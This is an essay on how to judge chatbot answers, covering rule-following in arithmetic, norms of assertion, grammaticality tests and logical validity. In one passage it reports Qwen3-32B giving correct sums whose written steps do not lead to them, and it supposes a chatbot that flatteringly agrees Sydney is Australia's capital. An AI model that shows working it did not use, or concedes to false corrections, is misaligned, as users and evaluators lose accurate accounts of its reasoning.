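Barman and colleagues tested abstraction by giving ten models 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The model had to write the formula $(a-b-c)d$ and then apply it to a similar problem about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. Each model also solved the second problem directly. Qwen3-32B scored 91.6% directly and 86.9% through its formula, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% and 72.0%. The two models were therefore about 15 points apart when they used their formulas, but nearly equal on the ordinary test. When the researchers raised the largest quantities to 13 digits, the scores through the formula fell to 43.5% and 30.4%. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote the right formula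 for more than 85% of the problems.

They tested addition on fewer models. In one experiment, they trained six models, most of them very small, on sums up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. Lucie-7B, trained on numbers of up to 30 digits, got 98.6% of sums right within that range, 13.6% when the numbers had one or two more digits, and 2.3% when they had three or four more. In another experiment, they gave five models written instructions for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to zero.

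The plus/quus problem does not predict this collapse, contrary to what Barman and colleagues say. Kripke's sceptic is willing to assume that Ada adds perfectly, and his argument would apply just as well to a model that never got a sum wrong. Mistakes also don't show that somebody lacks the rule. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, forgetting to carry a digit casts no doubt on whether a person means addition by "+". Most people would go wrong adding two 35-digit numbers in their heads, and we count their answers as mistakes because we take them to be adding. A pattern in a model's wrong answers, such as 5 every time, would be better evidence that it followed some other rule.

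Barman and colleagues reply that a real rule-follower's accuracy should decline gradually as memory runs out, whereas these models fail abruptly just past the length they were trained on. This is a reasonable point about the six models in the training experiment, but the abrupt failure may have another cause. When the researchers retrained one of the six, Qwen3-0.6B, with position markers that showed which digits belonged in the same column, its accuracy on numbers three or four digits beyond the training range rose from zero to 34.2%. The markers contained nothing about carrying, so some of the difficulty was in lining up the digits. Barman and colleagues accept that longer sums test how a model represents long numbers as well as whether it can add them.

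The word problems have a similar weakness. When Qwen3-32B had the right formula, it reached the right answer in 181 of 191 cases with the original quantities but in only 90 of 191 with the largest. It did hardly better on the large quantities (45.3%) when the researchers labelled them and let it solve the problem without its formula. Long arithmetic was presumably the obstacle. The researchers also switched off the Qwen models' extended reasoning and limited the length of answers, and none of the ten models is among the leading ones of 2026. The drops in accuracy are therefore weak evidence about which rule, if any, the models followed, though they are good evidence that these models were unreliable at long sums under these conditions.

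A model can give a correct answer that does not follow from the steps it wrote down. Asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, Qwen3-32B wrote 0 for every digit of the running result. Its steps led to 100,000, yet it gave the correct answer, 96,460. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct record of the procedure, so it must have reached most of them by a different route from the one it displayed. That route may have been sound, but a judge who saw the procedure alongside the right total and concluded that the model had followed that procedure would usually have been mistaken. In a test with 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, where the prompt stated the rule, OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct answered 57.4% correctly but gave sound working for only 17.6%.

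### Conforming to a norm and taking part in it

Barman and colleagues also think that the communal reply works better for people than for models. A community keeps correcting its speakers, while a test only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgements. Outside tests, though, users correct chatbots every day. Whether these exchanges amount to following a rule depends on what the chatbot does with the correction.

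*Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes *norm conformance* from *norm participation*. A program that captions photographs conforms to a norm if it reliably outputs "there is a tiger" for pictures of tigers. A person who says the same thing can also treat the norm as a reason. If a friend objects that the animal has spots and so must be a leopard, the speaker can look again and either concede or argue. People sometimes argue about the norm itself. In 1893, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists class them as fruit.

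Schlangen argues that even a highly accurate program may need correcting, so the distinction still matters. On this view, accuracy is a match with a set of labels, and outside a few fields no single set is the correct one. For example, people can disagree about what counts as a weed.

When Schlangen wrote this, GPT-3 was a leading model, and it could not do much with an objection. Chatbots have since improved a great deal. Williams and Bayne (2024) observe in *Chatting with Bots* that advanced ones defend their claims, explain their reasons and retract what they cannot support, imperfectly but impressively. Offering a chatbot bad objections along with good ones is one way to test whether this is more than imitation. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the chatbot apologises and agrees, it has only appeared to accept correction. A chatbot that rejects that claim but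 concedes when a user points out a real error is at least responding to reasons.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any behaviour could settle whether a model itself can be right or wrong. For Fenoglio, taking part in a norm-governed practice means having a position in that practice where others can challenge and sanction the participant, who then bears the consequences. In a conversation with a chatbot, only the human has such a position, and a more capable model would not change that. This is a useful warning against inferring responsibility from fluency. It also means that no experiment on a model could count for or against the claim. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. On this view, a model can be right or wrong only if someone can hold it to what it says, a condition philosophers have discussed mainly as a question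 about assertion.

### The norms of assertion

People criticise assertions for being false and for being guesses. Philosophers have tried to explain both criticisms with a single norm for assertion as such. The main candidates are to say only what is true, only what one knows, and only what one has good reason to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* reviews the cases where these norms give different results.

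| Case | Truth norm | Knowledge norm | Justification norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man says he has a cat at home, unaware that burglars have just taken it | Broken | Broken | Kept |
| A woman reads 4.35 off a clock that stopped days ago, and by luck it is 4.35 | Kept | Broken | Kept |
| A teacher who believes in creationism tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, because the evidence supports it | Kept | Broken, since she does not believe it | Kept |
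| Someone tells a friend "Your ticket did not win" only because the odds were tiny, and it did not | Kept | Broken | Disputed |

The man with the cat seems to have done nothing wrong, which counts in favour of the justification norm. Defenders of the other two norms reply that he broke the rule but has an excuse. The philosopher Keith DeRose would call his assertion improper in the primary sense, because it breaks the rule, but proper in a secondary sense, because he reasonably thought he was keeping it. Critics find this distinction suspiciously convenient. The lottery case favours the knowledge norm, since it sounds wrong to tell someone flatly that their ticket lost when you have only worked out the odds.

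Experiments have not settled whether an assertion must be true or only justified. The philosopher John Turri told people about Maria, whose inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex, and asked whether she should tell a guest that she owns one. Most said no, which suggested that people expect assertions to be true. Later researchers asked instead whether such an assertion was permissible or appropriate, and most participants accepted it if the speaker had good reasons. Marsili and Wiegmann then found that Turri's participants had taken "should" to mean what would serve Maria's aims. The recent studies therefore support the justification norm, though more research is needed, according to the encyclopedia.

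A grader can apply all three standards to a chatbot's output without deciding whether the chatbot itself is subject to any of them. Suppose a chatbot gives a museum's closing time from the museum's own website, but the museum changed its hours this morning. The output is false but well supported, like the remark about the cat. Saying that the chatbot broke a norm goes further, because it implies that the chatbot was subject to that norm.

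### Whether anyone can sanction a chatbot

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that the norms of assertion do not yet apply to chatbots. They say an asserter must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, meaning roughly that the outputs are supposed to be true or informative, and the agents that deal with it must be able to sanction it. A base model fails the first requirement because its outputs are only supposed to be probable continuations of a text. Further training for correctness, or for agreement with its sources, may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn hold that even models trained this way cannot be sanctioned.

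As Williams and Bayne explain the argument, sanction has three conditions. Listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Users can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human feedback may make a model sensitive to people's assessments. But losing credibility doesn't harm the model. Butlin and Viebahn think a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it, and they see little reason to believe this of current chatbots.

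They defend the last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and cleans and recalibrates itself after enough reports. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds, but it would be strange to say that they punish it or that it asserts the temperature. The example is persuasive, though one might doubt whether a sanction has to hurt. Communities criticise false assertions partly to make speakers more careful and to warn listeners, and a correction that improved a model's later answers could do both. But this would still be maintenance, which does not make it fair to hold anything responsible. Whether the condition belongs in an account of assertion therefore depends on what assertion is mainly for. If its purpose is to pass on information, harm to the speaker seems irrelevant, but if its purpose is to take responsibility for a claim, as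 the philosopher C. S. Peirce thought, the condition is hard to avoid.

### The argument from respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, reaches the same conclusion from the ethics of conversation. Ideally, a person telling someone something fits what she says to what the listener wants to find out. Almotahari calls this *discursive respect* and argues that assertions at their best pass on knowledge through it. Anyone who receives such respect in a joint project owes it in return, because benefiting from it without returning it is free-riding. A man who asks a lost stranger whether she needs help, then walks off as she starts to explain, has treated her badly, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still responding owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that chatbots have no discursive respect for us, since otherwise we would owe them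 some in return. Without it they cannot cooperate in conversation, and so they cannot assert anything.

The argument is weakest where it infers that there is no respect because there is no debt. Almotahari defines discursive respect as a disposition to take the other person's conversational goal properly into account and act accordingly. A good chatbot does something quite like this when it asks whether the user means Canberra the city or Canberra the ship. But the debt comes from fairness, and it is hard to be unfair to something that nobody can make worse off. Almotahari suggests that this may be why we owe chatbots nothing. If so, closing the tab is harmless because the chatbot cannot be hurt, and the chatbot might still be cooperative.

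Almotahari would answer that a disposition for which nobody owes anything in return is too different from human respect to play the same role. He also uses "assertion" as a technical term for speech that passes on knowledge through cooperation, and he excludes the speech of very young children. He allows that people can learn from chatbots, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock. If we use "assertion" more broadly, his argument is a reason not to trust a chatbot in quite the way we trust a considerate friend, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot asserts anything.

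### Half-way to assertion

Williams and Bayne find the case that chatbots make assertions about as strong as the case that they don't. In favour, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function. Users also treat a false sentence as an error when it answers a factual question, but not when it appears in a short story they asked for. And chatbots defend and withdraw claims much as human speakers do. Against, chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, and are poor at keeping track of what other people think. They also face the problem about norms that Butlin and Viebahn raise.

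Williams and Bayne respond that most of these features come in degrees. A toddler who says "zoo!" when asked about her day is not clearly asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is partway to doing so. They call this *proto-assertion*, and they put chatbots in the same category for different reasons. For example, they cite Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns of activity inside two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Such a state plays at least part of the role that a belief plays in a person.

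The self-calibrating thermometer is a problem for this view too, as Williams and Bayne recognise, because it meets the same two conditions on sanction as a chatbot. They could reasonably rank it far below a chatbot, since it cannot explain a reading or tell a story. The comparison with toddlers is more useful in practice than a plain yes or no. When a child points at a rhinoceros and says "dinosaur", adults correct her without blaming her, and it could be appropriate to treat a chatbot the same way.

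### Speaking for somebody else

Perhaps a person or company makes the assertion and the chatbot only delivers it. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is making the request and is responsible for it. Philosophers call this *proxy* speech. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. The department endorses whatever the system issues, so the fines are the department's own acts.

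Williams and Bayne object that ordinary use of a general chatbot has no obvious equivalent of the father. Nobody at the company has seen the answer, and possibly nobody there has a view on the question. They also use Butlin and Viebahn's distinction between two kinds of proxy. The first kind is a mere channel, like somebody who reads out another person's script, and describing a chatbot this way makes it sound much simpler than it is. The second kind is a spokesperson who chooses her own words and makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks. A chatbot in that role would have to meet all the requirements that made it doubtful whether it could make assertions itself.

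The proxy view is most plausible where an organisation has adopted the output in advance, as the police department has. It also works when a person reads a chatbot's draft, signs it and sends it. In other cases, it is better to separate asserting something from being answerable for it. A bakery is answerable for a piece of glass in a loaf, even though it made no claim about the glass. Schlangen similarly argues that organisations must take responsibility for the commitments their systems appear to make, because the systems cannot suffer the consequences.

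### Which verdicts need a speaker

Suppose an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she can take a 10 kg bag into the cabin for free, when the limit is 7 kg. The output is false whether or not anyone asserted it. If the chatbot adds that every airline allows 10 kg, a judge can check that the conclusion follows from this premise and that the premise is false. The judge can do all this without deciding what kind of thing produced the text. The judge can also call the chatbot unreliable if it often gets such limits wrong, in the same sense that a calculator can be unreliable.

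A false answer is not necessarily a lie, because a lie is normally an assertion that the speaker believes to be false. If managers at the airline knew the limit and set up the chatbot to give the wrong figure, they used it to lie to the passenger. If nobody knew about the error, nobody lied, but the airline may still be to blame for failing to test the chatbot. Blaming the chatbot itself would require showing that it can be held responsible, and neither a false answer nor a fluent apology shows that.

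The passenger then tells her sister that 10 kg is fine. This is certainly an assertion, and it breaks the truth norm and the knowledge norm. Whether it also breaks the justification norm depends on how much reason she had to trust the airline's chatbot.

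## Checking an answer against the grammar of a language

Anyone who knows standard English can mark answer B, "Canberra are the capital of Australia", as ungrammatical without knowing who or what wrote it. This doesn't settle whether the writer has learned English grammar, because a fluent speaker can type "are" by accident and a tourist can read a grammatical sentence out of a phrasebook. Someone grading a chatbot's answers needs to judge only the text, but most of the research is about whether models have learned the grammar.

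There is much less disagreement about the text models produce. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models, credits large models with mastery of normal usage. Murphy and colleagues, whom it answers, accept that models capture statistical regularities in text but deny that they infer grammar as people do. One of their prompts defines "glart" as both a noun for a group of alien creatures and a verb meaning to please. The reply questions whether a model has to pass such a test before linguists can learn anything from the model, but acknowledges that other prompts in the set are less fanciful.

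### Grammatical, acceptable and probable

A sentence is *grammatical* if it conforms to the rules of a language. It does not have to make sense or be common. In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky showed this by inventing the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is nonsense and which presumably nobody had written before. English speakers still hear it as well formed, whereas "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" sounds like a jumble.

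Common sentences can also be ungrammatical. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table." The verb should agree with "key", but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. Sentences like this are almost certainly more common than the grammatical sentence "The key to the cabinets is too rusty to fit the keyhole."

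*Acceptability* is how well formed a sentence seems to speakers, and it depends on meaning and ease of reading as well as grammar. "The letter that the lawyer who the bank had hired wrote was lost" is grammatical. It means that the bank hired the lawyer, the lawyer wrote the letter, and the letter was lost. Linguists call this nesting of clauses *centre embedding*. Many readers will give up on the sentence, and some won't notice if "wrote" is removed, even though removing it makes the sentence ungrammatical. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they infer it from what speakers find acceptable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) allows that grammaticality itself could come in degrees, as acceptability does.

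### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

The simplest way to test a model's grammar is to prompt it to judge whether sentences are grammatical. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct in English. The sentences covered eight constructions, and half were ungrammatical. Each model received every sentence ten times. The models were right 57.2% of the time, barely above chance, and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. None of them beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. The 80 people who took the test were much better at identifying those sentences, and their answers to the same sentence varied less than the models' did.

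Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatically correct also tests whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. They instead used *minimal pairs*, in which one sentence is grammatical, the other is not, and the two differ only in the grammatical feature at issue. The GPT-3 models nearly always gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, except in centre embedding, where people had also done badly (47.1% correct). The researchers also compared the sentences' *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to a string. The lower a sentence's surprisal relative to its partner's, the more often people had accepted it (correlations of −0.74 and −0.67).

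They also doubted the answer key. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted sentences with adverbs in that order. They then repeated the original test with the exact prompt the human participants had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except the older GPT-3. Both GPT-3 models still scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 beat the human participants.

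Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, answered that this held humans and models to different standards, because people had judged one sentence at a time while the models' probability test compared two. *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans* (2024), by the same three researchers, makes the case at length. They looked for the surprisal threshold that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but even that threshold sorted only 60% and 58% of the sentences correctly for the two GPT-3 models, and between 55% and 61% for thirteen other models. They also objected that the repeated test had counted "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" as a correct C, and they suspected that GPT-4's training data included the test sentences from the web.

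The complaint about double standards is fair if the claim is that models judge sentences as people do. It is weaker against the claim that models have learned the contrasts, since a minimal pair holds everything else constant. But the test by Dentella and colleagues is more relevant to somebody who wants a chatbot to proofread a letter, because that user will ask about single sentences in words.

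### What newer models do

These results are for models that are long out of date. In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), Dentella, Günther and Leivada themselves reported that GPT-4 judged 40 of the sentences with 80% accuracy, compared with 76% for people. It did better than people only on the grammatical sentences, and it still changed its answers slightly more often (12.5% compared with 9.6%).

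Current models do even better on ordinary contrasts. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna on 348 pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection of English minimal pairs. About 20 people had already chosen the more natural sentence in each pair. The models' choices matched the majority's on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, compared with 86.9% for a single person and 93.4% for a panel of five.

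But for 19 of the pairs, no more than half the people had chosen the sentence BLiMP marks as good. The models caught only 9% to 20% of these pairs, while a single person caught 47%. Nineteen pairs are too few for a precise comparison, but the models seem to have given the textbook answer even where speakers did not share it. The models' errors also resembled those of the smaller models that such collections are meant to test. When Tang and Qu used Gemini's ratings to remove doubtful pairs from BLiMP and a similar French collection, the average score of ten small models rose by 5.6 points. Removing the same number of pairs at random made no difference.

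The advice to measure probabilities instead of asking the model also looks less sound now. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports that training a base model to follow instructions consistently makes its probabilities a worse guide to grammaticality, while direct questions can reveal knowledge that the probabilities miss. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, compared the two methods on emphasis. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to her friend and nothing to anyone else, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Probabilities beat chance in all seventeen models and did better than questions in the small ones. In the larger Gemma 4 models, asking which sentence was better was much more accurate. Pasternak suggests that models seldom emphasise a word unprompted, so both sentences get low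 probabilities, which makes them harder to compare.

Both of Mary's sentences are grammatical, so this is a test of meaning in context, but it is still evidence against treating either method as the true measure of a model's knowledge. Pasternak compares probabilities to speaking and prompts to understanding, and people can be better at one than the other. A chatbot that correctly rejects "The key to the cabinets are" when asked might still write it.

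### Splitting a probability into message and grammar

Researchers used minimal pairs for years with only an informal justification. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, supply a formal one. They imagine that a writer has a message $m$ and either puts it into words according to the rules ($g=1$) or makes an error ($g=0$). The probability of a string $s$ is then

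$$P(s) = \sum_{m}\sum_{g\in\{0,1\}} P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is how often people express the message, $P(g\mid m)$ is how often they get its grammar right or wrong, and $P(s\mid m,g)$ is how likely the result is to be this exact string. The formula multiplies these three probabilities for each message that could have led to the string, then adds up the products.

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has just one grammatical wording, counting a different choice of wording as a different message. They also assume that errors are rare, with a probability of about $\epsilon$, and that a faulty string usually resembles the correct one. Take a grammatical sentence $s$ and a partner $s'$ that is one error away from it. The formula then reduces to

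$$\log P(s) \approx \log P(m), \qquad \log P(s') \approx \log P(m) + \log \epsilon + c$$

The term $c$ depends on how many other errors the writer could have made and how common the neighbouring messages are, but Hu and colleagues treat it as constant. Subtracting one line from the other cancels the contribution of the message and leaves only the effect of the error, so comparing the two probabilities in a minimal pair can reveal something about grammar even though neither does so alone.

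Their illustration combines "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Of the eight possible strings, only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2 nevertheless gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than "The moon emerge". The Earth has one moon, so people rarely write about several, and in this case that rarity lowered the probability more than the grammatical error did. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids the problem, because both are about one moon.

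Names can have the same effect. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical and "He went to the store herself" is not, but people write about "he" far more often than about "Cordelia". Suppose the message about a man is 10,000 times as common as the one about Cordelia, and the grammatical error makes a string 1,000 times less likely. Even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would then assign the ungrammatical string ten times the probability of the grammatical one.

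Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, using two models for each language. First, if the probability of a shared message contributes to the probability of both sentences in a pair, the two sentences' probabilities should rise and fall together, and less so when their meanings differ more. The results largely matched this prediction. Second, the gap in probability within a pair should match the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both languages, although the expected weakening in pairs with less similar meanings appeared only in English. Third, probability should do a poor job of separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when all the sentences are mixed together.

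To test this last prediction on the English sentences, they calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. None of the five scoring methods got above 0.75, even those that corrected for length or for rare words. On the original pairs, the models chose the grammatical sentence about 80% of the time. The advantage for pairs is smaller than the theory might suggest, but this comparison uses the best result from the five methods.

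### Why no cut-off separates good sentences from bad

The search by Leivada and colleagues for a level of surprisal that separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings was bound to fail. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. English has no longest sentence, because a writer can always add another clause. Infinitely many grammatical sentences therefore fall below any probability cut-off, however low. A language model also gives every ungrammatical string some probability, so each one is more probable than infinitely many grammatical sentences. Dividing surprisal by length reduces this problem, but sentences of the same length still differ enormously in how often people want to express their meaning.

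A grader using a list of surprisals would face the same difficulty. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues started from sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending. In eight models, "water cold" raised surprisal about as much as "cold tears" did, and "cold laptops" raised it more, though only "water cold" is ungrammatical. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability differences alone cannot show what a model knows about syntax. The result fits the formula of Hu and colleagues fairly well, since a grammatical sentence can still be improbable if people rarely have reason to say what it means. The two camps now agree that a high surprisal does not show what is wrong with a sentence, but they still disagree about whether a carefully matched pair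 can.

Some researchers have tested for grammaticality using a model's internal activity instead of its probabilities. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary sentences, damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier to use a model's internal activity to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies. The classifier did better than probability on collections of real grammatical errors, but worse at picking out implausible events. A version trained only on English also worked to some extent in six other languages, though probability remained better on Dutch minimal pairs. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, found a similar internal separation in 25 models, which plausibility and other features of the sentences could not fully explain. These results count against the linguist Roni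 Katzir's claim that the distinction between grammatical and likely is "entirely foreign" to language models. They don't show that a model uses the distinction when it writes, because a classifier can pick up information that plays no part in choosing the next word.

### Whose grammar counts

All of these tests need an answer key, and speakers do not always agree with the key. Dentella and colleagues marked "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves" as ungrammatical, but it may be grammatical for people who use "themselves" for one person. Hu and colleagues found that the participants fell into two groups on sentences of this kind, one that followed the key and one that accepted everything. Tired participants would more plausibly make scattered mistakes than share the same pattern of answers, so some participants probably had a different grammar.

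Prescriptive rules, which teachers and style guides enforce, can reject a sentence that the answer key counts as grammatical. Dentella and colleagues count one sentence as grammatical even though it has "who" where, they admit, many sticklers would insist on "whom". They also point out that researchers often ask participants to judge by their own usage and ignore what counts as proper. This works even for dialects that no school teaches, but the judgments apply only to the participant's own variety. For example, "Canberra are winning" is normal in British English when talking about a rugby team, but many Americans would want "is".

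The French pairs that Tang and Qu used show how much speakers' judgments depend on the instructions. Twelve speakers of Quebec French had chosen the sentence in each pair that they found well written. In a sentence about most of Pierre's friends organizing a party, they split evenly between "organisent" and "organise", because the verb can agree with either the friends or the word "majorité". None of the seven checks that Tang and Qu built from the three models flagged that pair as doubtful. In another pair, eleven of the twelve speakers preferred "copinages" to the English loanword "plugs", but six of the seven checks did not support their choice. That pair is about vocabulary, and a speaker who rejects "plugs" as bad writing may still say it every day.

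In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025) think the problem is more basic than badly chosen keys. They argue that a language is a vast network of *constructions*, learned patterns that pair a form with a use, and that few of these patterns apply as generally as a rule of algebra. For example, "ago" normally follows a period of time, but people easily understand "three rest stops ago". "Explain him the problem" sounds odd, even though it follows the same pattern as the acceptable "Tell him the problem". "Meeting you is pleasing to me" follows the rules, but English speakers have more usual ways to say it. They conclude that when a model fails a test of strict rules, it may be behaving as people do. They also cite evidence that people's judgements of textbook examples form a gradual scale instead of two groups.

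Leivada and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a sentence either violates a rule or does not, and that only acceptability comes in degrees. Graded judgements cannot settle the question, because a strict rule combined with readers' varying tolerance could also produce them. But "Explain him the problem" is a problem for the strict view, which needs a special restriction for "explain" and for many other verbs. Weissweiler and colleagues accept that some constructions behave almost exactly like rules. Agreement between a singular subject and its verb is a good candidate, so their argument does not excuse "The key are", but it does give some reason not to mark a sentence down merely because a general rule forbids it.

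### Marking an output

Suppose that a swimming pool in Leeds asks a chatbot for a notice and gets this:

> The key to the lockers are at the front desk. Each swimmer must lock their own locker. The staff is happy to help anyone who they see struggling.

The marker should first decide which variety and level of formality the text has to suit. Here, the text should be in everyday British English, whereas a translation exam or a legal contract would call for a stricter standard. The pool may have a style guide with further requirements, but breaking those is not a grammatical error.

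Next, the marker looks for the nearest grammatical sentence that the text could have been meant to express, and counts the changes needed to reach it. The first sentence of the notice needs one change, which could be made in two ways. "The key to the lockers is" fits if the pool has a master key, and "The keys to the lockers are" fits if each locker has its own. The marker can record one error without knowing which is right, but anyone checking the facts will need to know, so the marker should write down both readings and ask the pool how many keys there are. If a passage is so garbled that several quite different messages are equally close, the marker should record that it has no clear meaning and leave its truth unmarked.

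Usage varies on the other three candidates. "Each swimmer" with "their" is ordinary English. "The staff is" is acceptable in Britain, although "are" is more common there. "Who they see" would trouble only a reader who insists on "whom". A marker who is unsure can write out both versions and ask several speakers of the variety which they would use. One speaker is not enough, because in about five of every six cases where a judge in Tang and Qu's English data rejected BLiMP's preferred sentence, most of the other judges disagreed. A chatbot is useful for a first pass over a long text, but its agreement with the textbook is poor evidence about usage that speakers dispute.

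The notice therefore has one grammatical error and three points that the pool may choose to change. If it had no grammatical errors, that would not prove that the chatbot follows the rules of English, just as Ada's past sums did not prove that she meant plus. The text could still contain slips. "The keys to the lockers are at the front desk" is grammatical, but if the pool has only a master key, the "s" in "keys" is a mistake that a grammar check cannot find.

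## Checking an answer against logic

A vegetarian asks a chatbot whether she can eat a particular cheddar, and gets this reply:

> Yes, it's vegetarian. Cheese made with animal rennet isn't vegetarian, and this cheddar is made with microbial rennet.

Rennet curdles the milk, and traditional rennet comes from calves' stomachs. The reply is grammatical and may be entirely true, but its reason doesn't establish the answer. A judge can work this out without knowing anything else about the cheese.

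### Testing an argument

A valid argument, whose conclusion must be true if its premises are, is also *sound* if its premises really are true. Statements are *consistent* if they could all be true together. An argument is therefore valid exactly when its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion:

$$P_1,\dots,P_n \models C \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \{P_1,\dots,P_n,\neg C\}\ \text{is inconsistent}$$

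Here $\models$ means "entails" and $\neg$ means "not". To show that an argument is invalid, a judge needs a *counterexample*, a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

The first step is to write the argument out in order, since conversational answers often begin with the conclusion:

- No cheese made with animal rennet is vegetarian.
- This cheddar is made with microbial rennet.
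- So this cheddar is vegetarian.

The chatbot presumably also meant that the cheddar contains no animal rennet, so the judge can add that premise. But a cheddar containing bacon would still be a counterexample. The argument becomes valid if the judge also adds that nothing else in the cheese comes from a dead animal. Adding that all cheese without animal rennet is vegetarian would also make it valid, but the bacon cheddar shows that this premise is false. The premise about other ingredients is better because it might be true, but the judge should note that the chatbot didn't supply it. Any argument becomes valid if someone adds "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion", so the judge should give an argument little credit for being valid after repairs.

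An invalid argument can still give a good reason to believe its conclusion. A cheddar made with microbial rennet could contain bacon, but few cheddars do, so it is probably vegetarian. That may be enough for a shopper, but not for a mathematical proof.

A computer can look for counterexamples to an argument that depends only on words like "and", "or", "not" and "if" by trying every combination of true and false. With $n$ simple sentences there are $2^n$ combinations. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can give the right verdict on every argument once "all" and "some" are included. Checking a proof that somebody has written out in full is much easier, and a computer can always do it.

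### Whether anyone ought to believe what follows

Suppose the shopper believes that everything in the shop's left-hand cabinet is vegetarian and that the cheddar is in that cabinet. It follows that the cheddar is vegetarian. Then she reads "bacon" on the label. She shouldn't believe the conclusion just because it follows. She should probably give up her belief that everything in the cabinet is vegetarian, but logic alone doesn't determine which belief to drop.

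The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic is not a theory of reasoning. Logic is about what follows from what, while reasoning is about which beliefs to adopt, keep or abandon. He also pointed out that every belief has endless trivial consequences, and that believing them all would be a waste of time. For example, "Paris is in France" entails "Paris is in France or Peru". In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, but someone who notices a contradiction in her beliefs should not start believing every statement. Because any conclusion follows validly from inconsistent premises, a judge should check that an argument's premises are consistent before giving it credit for being valid.

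John MacFarlane, in a 2004 paper on whether logic is normative for thought, looked for *bridge principles*, which would connect facts about validity with what people ought to believe. Many versions are possible. Each of these four begins "If A and B entail C, then":

| Bridge principle | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| if you believe A and B, you ought to believe C | Someone with two absurd beliefs ought to add a third |
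| you ought to believe C or else stop believing A or B | It requires belief in endless trivial consequences |
| you ought not to believe A and B while believing that C is false | It condemns an author who expects her book to contain a mistake |
| believing A and B gives you some reason to believe C | It leaves open how strong the reason is |

The first three principles are also very demanding when an entailment is hard to see. Under them, anyone who accepted the usual axioms of mathematics in 1950 would have been at fault for not believing Fermat's Last Theorem, which nobody proved until the 1990s. One could limit the principles to entailments a person knows about, but MacFarlane objected that the less logic people knew, the more freedom they would then have to believe what they liked.

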